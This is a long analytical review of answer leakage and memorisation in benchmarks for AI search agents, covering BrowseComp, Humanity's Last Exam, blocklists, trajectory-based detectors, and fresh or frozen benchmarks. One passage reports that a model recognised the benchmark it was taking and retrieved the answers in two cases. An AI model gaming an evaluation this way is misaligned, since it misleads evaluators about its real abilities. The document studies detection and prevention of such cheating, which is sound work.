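Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on HLE-149. The agent scored 24.8% on that benchmark overall and 20.8% on the 77 questions with no detected leakage, a gap that matches their estimate. But the agent found a leaked answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points to its score. The rest of the gap must come from something else, such as leaks that the judge missed or a difference in difficulty between those 77 questions and the rest.

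The study assumes, without testing it, that questions with and without leakage are equally hard. Its own MedQA results cast doubt on this, since the agent scored 88.0% on questions with metadata leakage and 92.8% on those without. The flagged questions were probably harder, perhaps because hard questions take more searches and each search could turn up a suspicious address. Han and colleagues avoided this problem in their rerun.

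The case for a substantial effect is stronger for MedMCQA, where about 24% of the questions leaked. The agent answered about 95% of those correctly, compared with 85% of the others. If the two groups were equally hard, the leaks raised the overall score by about 2.5 points. If the agent would otherwise have scored only 72.5% on the leaked questions, its overall average without search, the leaks raised the overall score by about 5.5 points. Search raised the score by 14.9 points in total, so on either assumption most of the gain came from something other than detected answers.

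Frequent leaks don't necessarily change a score much. Wang and colleagues gave 100 MedQA questions to Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent from Google, and found that for 60 of them it had visited a page with both the question and the answer. The agent scored 99% with search and 97% without, so leaks could have raised its score only slightly.

Another commercial agent, Valyu, had no leaks on the same 100 questions, perhaps because it searches a selected collection of sources that includes the medical database PubMed. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from the abstracts of PubMed articles, Wang and colleagues report Valyu's leakage rate as 78% in one place and 65 out of 100 in another. Both figures are high, but it is debatable whether all of these leaks are cheating, since a doctor with the same research question would also look for the study that answers it.

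### Corrections to a published score

A corrected score is the clearest evidence that leaks have a small effect on BrowseComp results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, first gave a BrowseComp score of 86.81% for a team of agents working together. In March 2026, Anthropic ran an improved detector over the agents' records and found 11 questions that the agents had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still got eight right. The corrected score was 86.57%, a drop of 0.24 points.

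Anthropic also found three such questions in its best single-agent run. It marked all three wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. If the agent could have solved some of them legitimately, that correction was too large. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, three newly detected cases lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

According to *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, nine of the 11 leaks came from public sources such as papers and blog posts. In the other two, the model recognized which benchmark it was taking and obtained the answers.

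These corrections cover only what Anthropic's original detector missed, so they don't show how much contamination there would be without precautions. The eight correct reruns don't prove that the agents found evidence for those answers, because a model may have memorized an answer, or an agent may have found a leak that the new blocklist doesn't cover. The result of a single rerun of 11 questions also depends a lot on chance.

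Still, the corrections are small compared with what models can answer from memory. Anthropic's improved detector found leaks on fewer than 1% of questions, while *LiveBrowseComp* reports closed-book pass@4 scores of 20% to 44%. The two tests used different models and methods, but the difference is large. If published answers seriously distort BrowseComp scores, they probably do so more through training data than through live search.

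### Leaked sources in longer answers

Leakage also had little effect in a test of longer answers. *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) took questions from published survey articles in 75 academic fields and asked systems to answer in about 250 words. Another model scored each answer against a list of up to eight points it should cover. Most of those points came from the survey article, so a system that found the article might have had an advantage.

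The researchers removed the source articles from search results where they could. Many agents did not allow this, so the researchers also checked whether each answer's references included the source's title. Thirteen systems had some leakage. Coverage was higher on leaked questions for eight of them and lower for five, which is close to what chance would produce. On average, coverage was about 1.1% higher on leaked questions.

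| System | Answers that cited the source survey | Coverage without leakage | Coverage with leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet with web search | 30% | 71.3% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 2% | 66.9% | 68.5% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 28% | 74.8% | 71.9% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 21% | 74.5% | 75.5% |

A survey article, however, contains the relevant facts among many others, so the agent still has to find and select them. This resembles question-context leakage, which did not reliably help Wang and colleagues' agent either. The check also misses articles that a system read but did not cite. *ResearchQA* therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a page gives the exact answer to a short question.

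Rates are also low outside question answering. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, report that agents passed by finding a solution in 0.3% of records from a hacking benchmark and 0.1% of records from a coding benchmark. Both figures are lower bounds, and these tasks rely less on the open web than BrowseComp does.

### Pages that agents create by searching

Agents can add to the contamination. As Anthropic explains in *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, some shopping sites turn every search query into a permanent web page, even if they sell nothing that matches. The sites seem to do this to attract visitors who later type the same rare phrase into a search engine. In one example, a long query about an anonymous eighth-grader's first blog post became the address of a page on a retailer's site.

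Suppose an agent searches for "Margaret Rennick born Kelso" and the query reaches a shopping site that works this way. The site creates a page with those words in its address and title, and a search engine may later index the page. The next agent with the footbridge question is likely to write similar queries, because it starts from the same clues, and its results may include the page with the first agent's guess. If that guess was right, the page leaks the answer.

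The same thing happens when the guess is wrong. A page titled "Margaret Rennick born Melrose" could seem to confirm the next agent's wrong guess, and if several agents make the same mistake, several pages will seem to support it. Such pages could lower scores as well as raise them. A page without an answer can still show how an earlier agent broke the question into steps.

These pages are harder to prevent than copies of a dataset because they can appear even if nobody publishes the benchmark, and their number can grow each time someone runs the test. Keeping the questions private would not fully solve the problem if agents still search the live web, because their queries can reveal parts of the questions. Nobody has yet published a measurement of how often these pages change an agent's answer.

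### Blocking sites and reviewing records

The usual defense is a blocklist, which stops an agent from searching or opening certain addresses. Anthropic published the list of 27 patterns it used when testing Claude Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam. Some patterns block whole websites, including Hugging Face and the homework site Course Hero, while others block a single post on X or one article on Medium. The list also includes Japanese and Chinese sites, since a leak can be in any language.

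A blocklist stops only the leaks that someone has already found or predicted. It misses new copies on unlisted sites and pages whose addresses have no connection to the benchmark. Broad keywords catch more leaks but also remove useful pages. Wang and colleagues' detection list, for example, includes the keyword "test". If an evaluator blocked every address containing that word, a medical agent could lose access to pages about blood tests.

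Han and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators block websites, search the text of retrieved pages for exact benchmark questions, and have people or language models review the agents' records. Text matching can find a copy at any web address, though it would miss a paraphrase or translation. Han and colleagues also ask developers to report which filters they used and how the filters changed the results.

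CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, published in late 2025 by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives more detailed advice on reviewing records. CAISI used several language models as independent reviewers and first instructed them to flag too much so that they would miss less. People then checked the flagged cases and refined the instructions. The reviewers were more reliable when they had the intended solution and examples of acceptable and unacceptable behavior.

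CAISI also advises evaluators to limit internet access, state the rules in the task instructions and enforce them when scoring. It now runs its own coding tests offline and lets agents in its hacking tests reach only approved sites. Search benchmarks can't remove search, because it is the skill they test, but they can replace the live web with a fixed corpus. They can more easily follow CAISI's advice to write the access rules into a benchmark's documentation. CAISI's staff had been running one coding benchmark with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and they discovered the difference only by reading the others' published records.

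NIST has since taken up the subject more broadly. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited public comments until March 31, 2026, on a draft guide to testing language models. In July 2026, NIST also announced a program that tests models on data their developers cannot see, which is meant to keep test data out of training data (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*). The program begins with models that process images in areas such as genomics and public safety video, so it does not yet cover search agents.

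Some developers now disclose their precautions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes a blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam and says that another Claude model reviewed every record. When Anthropic confirmed that the agent got an answer from a source about the exam, it marked the answer wrong. It also let the agent open only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as those in search results. Anthropic warns that the training data may include some of the source papers for a separate set of mathematics problems.

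In the section on Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic does not report how many answers it marked wrong for this reason. Readers can see what precautions the company took, but not how much they changed the score. The correction for Claude Opus 4.6 was more informative because it included the number of flagged questions, the scores before and after, and the result of rerunning the questions.

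## Whether a shortcut query can be told apart from an honest deduction

Anthropic could count the leaked answers in its BrowseComp runs because reviewers could see where the agents had found them. An answer from a model's memory has no such source. The only sign of it is that the agent produces a name before reading anything that could have supplied it, and the agent could also have deduced that name from the clues. These early names are fairly easy to find, but it is much harder to tell whether the agent remembered or deduced them, and there seems to be no published method that does so reliably.

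### Checking a trajectory

An evaluator could build a detector from steps that several studies have already used:

1. List the names to look for: the answer, every intermediate person, place or thing that the solver was supposed to discover, and the usual variants of each.
2. Put everything in the trajectory in order, including the question, the visible reasoning, the queries and the results.
3. Find where each name first occurs in the question, in retrieved text, in the visible reasoning and in a query.
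4. Flag any name that reaches a query before the question or a retrieved text has supplied it.
5. Send unclear cases to a judge, who reads the trajectory up to that query and decides whether the agent could have worked the name out.

If *p* is the position of a name's first occurrence, the fourth step flags the name when

*p*(query) < min(*p*(question), *p*(retrieved))

A name that never occurs in one of these places has a position of infinity there. The question comes first in the record, so the rule never flags a name in the question.

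The fourth step therefore finds queries by real agents that break the rule for Deng and colleagues' reference solver.

Some benchmarks supply variants of the answer. For the TriviaQA question about the theater where *Hair* opened, the accepted answers are "Joe Papp", "Joseph Papp" and "Joseph Papirofsky". BrowseComp provides no intermediate names, so an evaluator would have to collect them from the supporting documents.

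The evaluator should put events in the order in which the model received them. If an agent sends three queries at once, none of them can have used the others' results, even if the log lists a result between two of the queries. Some agents clear their working text and start again from the question, as Deng and colleagues' agent does up to five times on BrowseComp. After a restart, an agent can't take a name from a page it read earlier, so the evaluator should check each attempt separately.

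### The footbridge example

Suppose an agent with the footbridge question produces this record:

| Position | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Question | In which town was the designer of the Aldbury footbridge born? |
| 1 | Reasoning | The designer may be Margaret Rennick. |
| 2 | Query | "Margaret Rennick birthplace" |
| 3 | Result | A directory lists the footbridge among Rennick's works but gives no birthplace. |
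| 4 | Reasoning | She may have come from Kelso. |
| 5 | Query | "Margaret Rennick born Kelso" |
| 6 | Result | A parish record says that she was born in Kelso. |

The procedure flags "Rennick" because it first appears in a query at position 2, before it appears in a result at position 3. It also flags "Kelso", which first appears in a query at position 5 and then in a result at position 6. The query containing "Rennick" is a near-neighbour query, and the one containing "Kelso" is an answer-naming query.

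Suppose the agent first searches for "Aldbury footbridge designer" instead. The result names Rennick and describes her birthplace as where the Teviot meets the Tweed, without naming the town. The agent reasons that this must be Kelso and searches for "Margaret Rennick born Kelso". The procedure no longer flags "Rennick", but it still flags "Kelso", because no result has contained that word. A judge should clear this case, since the agent deduced the town from a page it had read.

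*PrimeSeeker* (2026), a paper on supervising search agents, includes instructions that would suit such a judge. For each step of the expected solution, the judge must identify the event in the trajectory that supports it and give a minimal quotation or paraphrase. The judge also labels the evidence by type. "Anchor" evidence identifies something the question left unnamed or narrows it down considerably, "transition" evidence links two such things, and "answer" evidence identifies or verifies the final answer. In the first footbridge record, the anchor evidence for Rennick is the directory, which appears one step after the query that names her. Requiring a specific passage makes it harder for a judge to approve a name just because it turned out to be right.

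### Answer-before-evidence and answer hit time

Deng and colleagues define two related measures, both of which follow only the final answer. The first is the answer-before-evidence indicator. For a successful trajectory,

*I* = 1 if *p*ₘ < *p*ₜ, and *I* = 0 otherwise

where *p*ₘ is the position at which the correct answer first appears in the model's visible text, and *p*ₜ is the position at which it first appears in retrieved evidence. In both versions of the footbridge record, "Kelso" appears in the reasoning before any result, so *I* is 1.

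The second measure is answer hit time, the earliest round in which the answer appears anywhere:

*T* = min(*T*ₜ, *T*ₘ)

*T*ₜ is the first round in which the answer appears in retrieved evidence, and *T*ₘ is the first round in which it appears in the model's text. Anything before the first retrieval counts as round 0. An agent can make several searches in one round, so *T* values such as FORT's average of 46.9 count rounds, not searches.

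Hit time alone does not show whether an answer came from memory or an easy search. In the Pacific holding company case, the answer appeared in round 1 because the first search returned it, and the indicator is 0. In the Cleopatra case, the answer appeared in round 0 because the model proposed it, and the indicator is 1.

Hit time is still useful because much of an agent's searching can come after the answer has appeared, as it did in the OpenSeeker runs. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) also found that useful evidence often turns up early in a run. Deng and colleagues compared hit time with the cost of the longest chain of searches in which each search used something from an earlier result. The rank correlation was 0.31 for existing datasets and 0.36 for FORT, so a late answer is only a rough sign that the agent had to work through many dependent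 steps.

Neither measure counts shortcut queries. The indicator is 1 for an agent that writes "perhaps Kelso" in its reasoning but searches only with words from the question. It is 0 for an agent that remembers Rennick, searches for her by name and finds Kelso on the first page, even though that agent skipped half the search.

### Checking the indicator by hand

Deng and colleagues tested the indicator on 200 trajectories, half of which it had flagged. Three annotators with graduate-level research training read the trajectories in random order without knowing which ones were flagged. In 89.0% of the flagged trajectories and 3.0% of the unflagged ones, they judged that the model had proposed the correct answer before retrieval supported it.

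These results allow an evaluator to correct a raw count. Suppose the indicator flags 15% of an agent's successful runs. If the same error rates apply, the estimated true share is

0.15 × 0.89 + 0.85 × 0.03 = 0.159

or about 15.9%. False flags account for about 1.7% of all runs and missed cases for about 2.6%, so the errors nearly cancel.

The corrected share is 0.03 + 0.86*f*, where *f* is the flagged share, so the correction shrinks every difference between two systems or datasets by 14%. FORT's corrected share is 13.9% with its six controls and 25.4% without them, a gap of 11.5 points, compared with 13.4 before the correction.

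The sample was too small to estimate the 3% rate precisely. Three cases in 100 are consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 8.5%, and in the example above that rate applies to 85% of the runs. This uncertainty alone means the corrected share could be anywhere from about 14% to 21%.

The error rates also probably don't carry over to other datasets. The 89% and 3% are the shares of flagged and unflagged runs that showed the behavior, and both would normally be lower on questions where it is rarer. The indicator flagged only 2.1% of a Qwen model's successful runs on InfoSeek, another set of training questions. The formula raises this to 4.8%, but most of the 4.8% comes from assuming that 3% of the unflagged runs were missed cases.

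The result is very different if we assume the 200 trajectories came from a pool in which the indicator had flagged 15% of runs. The indicator would then have caught 84% of the real cases in that pool and wrongly flagged about 2% of the other runs. If those rates carried over to InfoSeek, the estimate would be only 0.2%. An evaluator who wants a reliable figure for a new benchmark should have people check a fresh sample from it.

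### Remembered or deduced

The annotators checked when the model named the answer, but that doesn't show how the model reached it. They were told not to confirm a case if retrieved evidence already supported the answer, so some of the 11 unconfirmed flags may have been deductions like the one from the two rivers. Others may have been false matches, and Deng and colleagues don't report how many were of each kind. The annotators would still have confirmed a case in which the model deduced the answer from the question alone.

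In one such case, the model connected the clues to Caesar, the civil war and the battle of Actium before searching, and concluded that the answer was Cleopatra. This was a deduction, but the facts linking its steps came from memory.

In the Jack Munro case, the query combined the copied phrase with the union's initials, "IWA", and a city, "Kelowna". The agent could have worked out "IWA" from the question, which says that the union's acronym could also stand for an international water association. The question describes the city as being in the southern interior of Canada's westernmost province, with a name that comes from an Indigenous word for "grizzly bear". An agent that names Kelowna without looking this up must have remembered it. Assigning one origin to the whole query would therefore hide differences in where its parts came from.

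One example question in *LiveBrowseComp* mentions a report by the world's main health agency, whose acronym is also an English question word. Any competent solver will search for the World Health Organization. That name appears in neither the question nor an earlier result, so the paper's method of tracing queries would class the search as coming from the model, even though the question's writer expected solvers to infer the name.

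Deng and colleagues' rule allows the reference solver to read and combine evidence, but forbids it from using question-specific knowledge about particular people, places or things. The solver could probably use the meaning of an acronym, but probably not the origin of Kelowna's name. Careful judges could disagree about whether it may use knowledge of where two Scottish rivers meet. An evaluator would need to write down what counts as general knowledge, give several judges the same cases and report how often they agree.

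Even then, a trajectory can show only that a deduction was possible. The evaluator could get stronger evidence by removing the page about the rivers and rerunning the search. If the agent still names Kelso, it didn't need that page. If it names Kelso in most runs with the page but hardly any without it, the page probably led it to the answer. The evaluator would have to run each version several times, because agents vary from one run to the next.

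### When the record is incomplete

All of these methods depend on what the record contains, and developers of commercial models often hide the full reasoning or release only a summary. An agent may think of Kelso at once but write nothing about it until a page mentions the town, in which case the answer-before-evidence indicator would be 0. Hidden reasoning can also make a good deduction look like a shortcut, because the judge sees "Kelso" in a query without the reasoning about the rivers that led to it.

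A model's visible reasoning can also omit things the model knows. In the 1951 case, the model may well have had the year in mind before it searched, because the question's first clue describes the international convention on refugees, commonly called the 1951 Refugee Convention. Deng and colleagues instead attribute the case to an overly specific clue about color television.

Paraphrased evidence also makes it harder to tell which names the agent retrieved. The page-reading tool in *LiveBrowseComp* returns a summary written for the agent's stated goal, so a saved copy of the original page may include names that the agent never saw. The evaluator should therefore save the summary. But if a language model writes the summary, it could add a name from its own memory, and the record would show that name as retrieved.

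### Answers that are hard to match

String matching works best when the answer is a rare name. Many answers are not:

- The answer to a yes-or-no question is a word that appears on countless pages and seldom in a useful query.
- A year can appear in any date. The answer to one *LiveBrowseComp* question is 2020, the year of a software vulnerability, and an agent could see that number many times before it learns anything about the vulnerability.
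- The answer to another *LiveBrowseComp* question is the product name WorkTime. A program that ignores capitals and spaces would find a match on any page that mentions work time.
- A variant can be too short. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepRetrieval*, show accepted answers that include "2" and "two" for a Star Trek film and "Thomas" for the football player Demaryius Thomas.

These accidental matches mostly make the detector miss shortcuts. If "2020" appears in an unrelated result, the detector treats the year as already supplied and clears every later query that contains it. For such answers, the evaluator should look for text that states the whole fact, such as that the vulnerability in question dates from 2020.

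Some questions include their own answer. One HotpotQA question asks whether Annie Morton or Terry Richardson is older, so an ordinary query will contain both names. Fact-checking has a similar problem. For the claim that the businessman Ron Dennis is unemployed, DeepRetrieval wrote a query that covered both employment and unemployment, so the right answer appeared only as one of two possibilities.

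An agent may also try several candidates in turn. Suppose it searches for "Margaret Rennick born Melrose", then "born Jedburgh", then "born Kelso". The detector flags only the Kelso query, which makes it look as if the agent remembered the answer. But if the agent was working through ten likely towns in random order, it had a 30% chance of reaching the right one within three queries. A single query can also list several candidates. When GPT-4o had to find another term for a pivot mounting, its query contained six phrases, including "swivel mounting" and "rotary mount". None was the answer, "trunnion", but a slightly longer list might have included it.

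Longer runs give an agent more opportunities to guess the right answer by chance, which could make those runs look more dependent on memory. Deng and colleagues built three training sets from existing data, with averages of 30, 65 and 100 searches per run. The agent named the answer before finding the evidence in 8.7%, 13.4% and 16.1% of runs. The three sets may also have contained different mixes of questions, and length does not explain everything, since the share was only 9.2% for FORT runs that also averaged 100 searches. An evaluator could report how many other candidates the agent named before the right one, because a correct first guess is much better evidence of memory than a correct seventh guess.

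### Wrong guesses

Like DeepRetrieval's cleaning test, the indicator detects only correct answers, and Deng and colleagues compute it only on successful runs. It therefore misses most wrong guesses. Suppose two agents each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One guesses before searching on 50 questions and the other on 12, and each guesses correctly on 10. If all these correct guesses lead to correct final answers, the indicator flags 10 of 60 successful runs (16.7%) for both agents, even though the first guesses about four times as often.

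This matters much more for judging whether an agent tends to guess than for estimating how many correct answers came from memory. To judge whether an agent tends to guess, the evaluator should apply the same test to every candidate the agent names, right or wrong, in every run. Checking failed runs would also reveal cases where the agent named the correct answer early and then abandoned it, which is one possible explanation for the low scores in *LiveBrowseComp*'s evidence-blocked test.

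The filter can also distort comparisons between groups of questions. Deng and colleagues repaired questions that their agent had failed to solve and questions that had been too easy. After the repairs, the indicator flagged 1.7% of the agent's successful runs on the previously unsolved questions and 12.4% on those that had been too easy. Part of this difference is to be expected, because a question that the agent could answer from memory would probably not have been in the unsolved group.

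### String matching, source tracing and model judges

| Method | What it misses | What it wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|
| String matching | Shortcuts whose names match by chance in earlier results, and answers in unlisted variants or other languages | Names the agent deduced or read in a paraphrase |
| Source tracing | Names the agent thought of but wrote down only after a result supplied them | Valid deductions, and wrong guesses if the aim is to count shortcuts |
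| Model judge | Shortcuts that seem justified because the judge also knows the answer | Deductions it cannot follow, and values that only roughly match |

*LiveBrowseComp* applied source tracing to queries. It can follow any name, including wrong ones, so it shows more of how an agent searches. The paper reports no error rate for the method.

Model judges can recognize paraphrases and follow an argument. In one analysis, Deng and colleagues used GPT-5.5 instead of string matching to judge whether two answers meant the same thing. But judges can be too generous. In their cleaning test, Jiang and colleagues gave the judge an example in which "8 million" counts as a match for a population of about 8.25 million. They report no human check of the judge's decisions in their account of that test.

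The methods work best in sequence. String matching can find most early names with little computation if the list of variants is good, and source tracing can add candidates missing from the list. A judge then needs to read only the flagged cases and a random sample of the rest. The evaluator needs that sample to estimate how many shortcuts the first two steps missed.

### Queries one step from the answer

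Near-neighbour queries are harder to detect because people agree on the answer, Kelso, but have no agreed list of its neighbours. Searching for "Rennick", "the Rennick family" or "Borders engineers" could bring an agent closer to Kelso.

One possible measure is link distance, the number of links between the page about the named thing and a page that states the answer. It is easy to compute on a fixed copy of Wikipedia, but it may not match how useful a query is. Scotland's page might link directly to Kelso's, yet a query about Scotland would hardly help. Rennick's name is the most useful one to know, but she might have no page at all.

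It would be more informative to measure how much the name helps the query find the gold evidence. For a query *q* that contains a name the agent had not yet read, the gain is

*G* = *R*(*q*) − *R*(*q*′)

where *R* is the share of the evidence documents that the search returns, and *q*′ is the same query with the name replaced by the question's own description. In the footbridge example, *q* is "Margaret Rennick birthplace" and *q*′ is "Aldbury footbridge designer birthplace". Suppose there are two evidence documents, the directory and the parish record. If *q* returns both and *q*′ returns only the directory, *G* is 0.5. A wrong guess such as "Hugh Carrow birthplace" would return neither, so its gain would be −0.5. This separates useful memories from bad guesses, which tracing the origin of a query does not.

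The evidence labels in BrowseComp-Plus already provide much of the necessary data. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* used human relevance labels to score what agents retrieved at each step. It found that accuracy correlated more closely with the total share of evidence retrieved than with the number of searches. But it did not test whether a remembered name had helped agents find that evidence.

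The gain depends on the search engine, and a useful synonym such as "DDAVP" for desmopressin could score as highly as a name the agent was supposed to discover. It also doesn't show whether the agent deduced the name. A query with a high gain should therefore count as a shortcut only if the name was on the evaluator's list and a judge found no earlier support for it.

The closest measure that people have checked is the entailment test by Yoon and colleagues. They suggest that others could adapt it to factual question answering, but they tested it only on fact verification. It also needs complete statements, and the query "Margaret Rennick birthplace" is not one. The judge would first have to write out the query's assumption, that Margaret Rennick designed the Aldbury footbridge, and then check whether the gold evidence entails it.

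There appears to be no validated measure of near-neighbour queries for search agents. Deng and colleagues came close when they had GPT-5.5 identify searches that used a name or fact from an earlier result. The same labels could identify searches whose names did not appear earlier in the record, but they did not report that count. To validate such a measure, annotators could read 100 flagged and 100 unflagged queries without knowing which were flagged, and decide whether the agent could have got each name from the question or from anything it had read.

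## Whether new questions, fixed corpora or altered facts remove the shortcut

No published method can reliably tell whether a model remembered a name or deduced it, so some researchers try to build tests where memory doesn't help. They ask about recent events, freeze the documents that agents search, replace real names with invented ones, or discard questions that a model can already answer. Each remedy blocks only some of the ways a model can get a leaked answer.

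### Questions about recent facts

A model cannot remember an event that happened after its developers collected the training data. The 335 questions in *LiveBrowseComp* therefore each depend on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built.

The questions come from six databases of dated records, covering world news, films and television, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes. Filters removed events whose main facts were available earlier, events famous enough for models to pick up quickly, and answers that might still change, such as a film's total box-office revenue. They cut the news database from 459,000 articles to about 1,000.

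Human annotators then wrote the questions. Each had first solved at least two of ten BrowseComp questions, to learn what kind of question to write. One annotator started from an eight-minute film released in March 2026 and wrote a question asking for its title. The only clue the question gives about one of the film's production companies is that it shares a name with a budgeting method from the 1970s.

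Other people checked the results by following the evidence page by page, looking for second valid answers among candidates from four language models, and searching for older pages that could replace the recent ones. They threw out any question that any of three testers solved within 30 minutes.

With no tools, every model scored below 2%. A separate group of people solved 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions they tried and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, so the two sets seem about equally hard for a human with a browser. Agents with search tools had much lower average accuracy over four attempts on LiveBrowseComp than on BrowseComp.

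| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
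| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

The paper reports a drop of roughly 25 to 40 points, but the table shows drops from 13.8 to 35.8, averaging 28.6. Both DeepSeek models drop by less than 25 points.

Recent facts stop a model from remembering the whole answer, but it can still remember some of the facts that lead to it. One question asks when a vulnerability appeared in an email marketing tool, and the answer is 2020. The recent clue is that this vulnerability's severity score is 0.7 points higher than that of a flaw disclosed in 2026. Another clue is that attackers could use two PHP files with very similar names. A model that remembers those files could search for the older vulnerability directly and never look up the recent one. The checkers made sure that older pages could not confirm the recent clue, but a solver could still ignore that clue.

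The remedy also doesn't stop agents from finding published copies of the test. LiveBrowseComp is on Hugging Face, and the agents it tests search the live web, so an evaluator still has to block websites and review records.

### Letting a program write the questions

Human annotation makes LiveBrowseComp expensive to replace. For *EvoBrowseComp*, released in June 2026, Wang and colleagues automated the work with three agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3.2. The first searches the web for facts from 2026 and drafts a question. The second discards doubtful new facts and overly familiar old ones. The third turns each draft into a graph of people, places and relations, and looks for paths to the answer that bypass the intended steps. The agents repeat this process at least five times per question.

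Six models then attempted each question three times. If more than 80% of the 18 attempts gave the same wrong answer, the system treated the question as having a second valid answer and dropped it. It also dropped questions that all six models could answer. The finished set has 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese, and people solved 22% of them within two hours.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 46.2% in English with tools and 9.0% without. In Chinese it scored 38.3% with tools and 14.0% without. The paper's statement that accuracy without tools stays below 11% therefore holds only for English.

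Some of these closed-book answers must be guesses. A Qwen3 model from July 2025 could not have been trained on facts from 2026, yet it correctly answered 3.5% of the English questions and 7.0% of the Chinese ones without tools. DeepSeek-V3.2, from late 2025, scored 6.3% and 10.3%, the second-highest score in each language, but it also wrote the questions, which may have made the answers easier for it to guess. A closed-book score of a few percent on a recent set is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorized any answers.

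Automation also lets more errors through. When people checked 400 of the questions against their evidence, 12.2% failed at least one test. Building *EvoBrowseComp* took about 40,000 hours of GPU time. Updates are planned only once a year, partly because of the cost and partly because there are not enough new facts.

### How quickly recent facts stop being new

A yearly update may be too slow. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how recent models' knowledge of financial facts is by having them answer, from memory, 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. The researchers fitted each model's monthly accuracy with a curve that starts at a high level, declines steadily and then levels off at a low one. They call the first month at the low level the model's boundary.

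The knowledge boundary was June 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol (released July 9) and GPT-6 Astra (released September 3), and March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash (released September 2). Knowledge fades gradually before the boundary. For Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, it began to decline with facts from October 2025 and reached its low level with facts from June 2026.

Models released in the second half of 2026 can therefore have been trained on information from early that year, when all of EvoBrowseComp's new facts were supposed to be absent from training data. LiveBrowseComp's sample film, from March 2026, could also be in some of these models' training data. Obscure facts probably stay useful for testing longer than financial news does, because fewer pages repeat them. Repeating the closed-book test on every new model would show how well the questions still prevent answers from memory.

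MuSiQue was designed in 2021 so that models would need the supplied text to answer its questions. But *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.3-70B scores over 26 out of 100 on it without any documents, measured by word overlap with the correct answer.

EvoBrowseComp's yearly update removes aged questions, but only those that most leading models can answer without tools. A question stays if only one model has memorized the answer, which is when it distorts comparisons between models most.

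### Freezing the documents

In BrowseComp-Plus, every agent searches a fixed corpus instead of the live web. To build the benchmark, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each BrowseComp question with its answer and asked it to find supporting web pages. o3 returned nothing usable for 124 of the 1,266 questions, and the researchers could not download every page for another 137. Human annotators then cut the remaining 1,005 questions to 830, rejecting those with incomplete evidence or other problems.

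To find the misleading documents, the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler searches, then collected up to 100 Google results for each search. On average, a question has 6.1 evidence documents and about 76 misleading ones.

Freezing the document collection keeps new copies of the test out of search results, although any copy already in the collection would stay. It also lets researchers measure the effect of the search engine separately from that of the agent. With the same documents and questions, GPT-5 scored 55.9% using keyword search and 70.1% using a strong vector-based retriever. On the live web, a gap of that size between two agents could come entirely from their search tools.

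This is why developers still use the set. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred family of models, gives BrowseComp-Plus scores for models with up to 36 billion parameters. For larger models, it uses the original BrowseComp and warns that the scores are not strictly comparable because the software around each model differs.

Tests that share the same documents can still differ in how much of each document agents can read. Chen and colleagues normally showed agents only the first 512 tokens of each result, a few hundred words. When they let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. The agents in *Jais 3* could open whole documents, so their scores are not comparable with most of Chen and colleagues' results.

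A fixed corpus doesn't change what a model remembers, so an agent can still put a remembered name in its first query. Without search, GPT-5 correctly answered 26.2% of BrowseComp-Plus questions and o3 answered 19.5%, while none of the other eight models exceeded 7.5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 and o3 may have trained on BrowseComp itself. The problem will probably grow, because the questions stay the same while each generation of models trains on more text.

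A small collection may even make a remembered name more useful. A search for "Margaret Rennick born Kelso" has to find the right page among 100,000 rather than the whole web, and few of the other pages will mention Kelso. No experiment has measured this effect.

The document collection may also favor agents built on OpenAI's models, because o3 proposed most of the evidence pages and those models may find them more easily. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

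### Changing the names

A benchmark can replace real people and places with invented ones so that solvers can't rely on what they remember about the real ones. The footbridge question might become "In which town was the designer of the Harrowmere footbridge born?", and the benchmark would rewrite every document so that the designer is Edith Callow and the town is Brackwell. The solver still has to find the designer and then her birthplace, but remembering facts about Rennick or Kelso won't help.

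Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, introduced a system called SeedRG that does this automatically. It takes a question from an existing benchmark, along with its supporting text, and proceeds in four steps:

1. A language model extracts a graph of the people, places and things involved and the relations between them.
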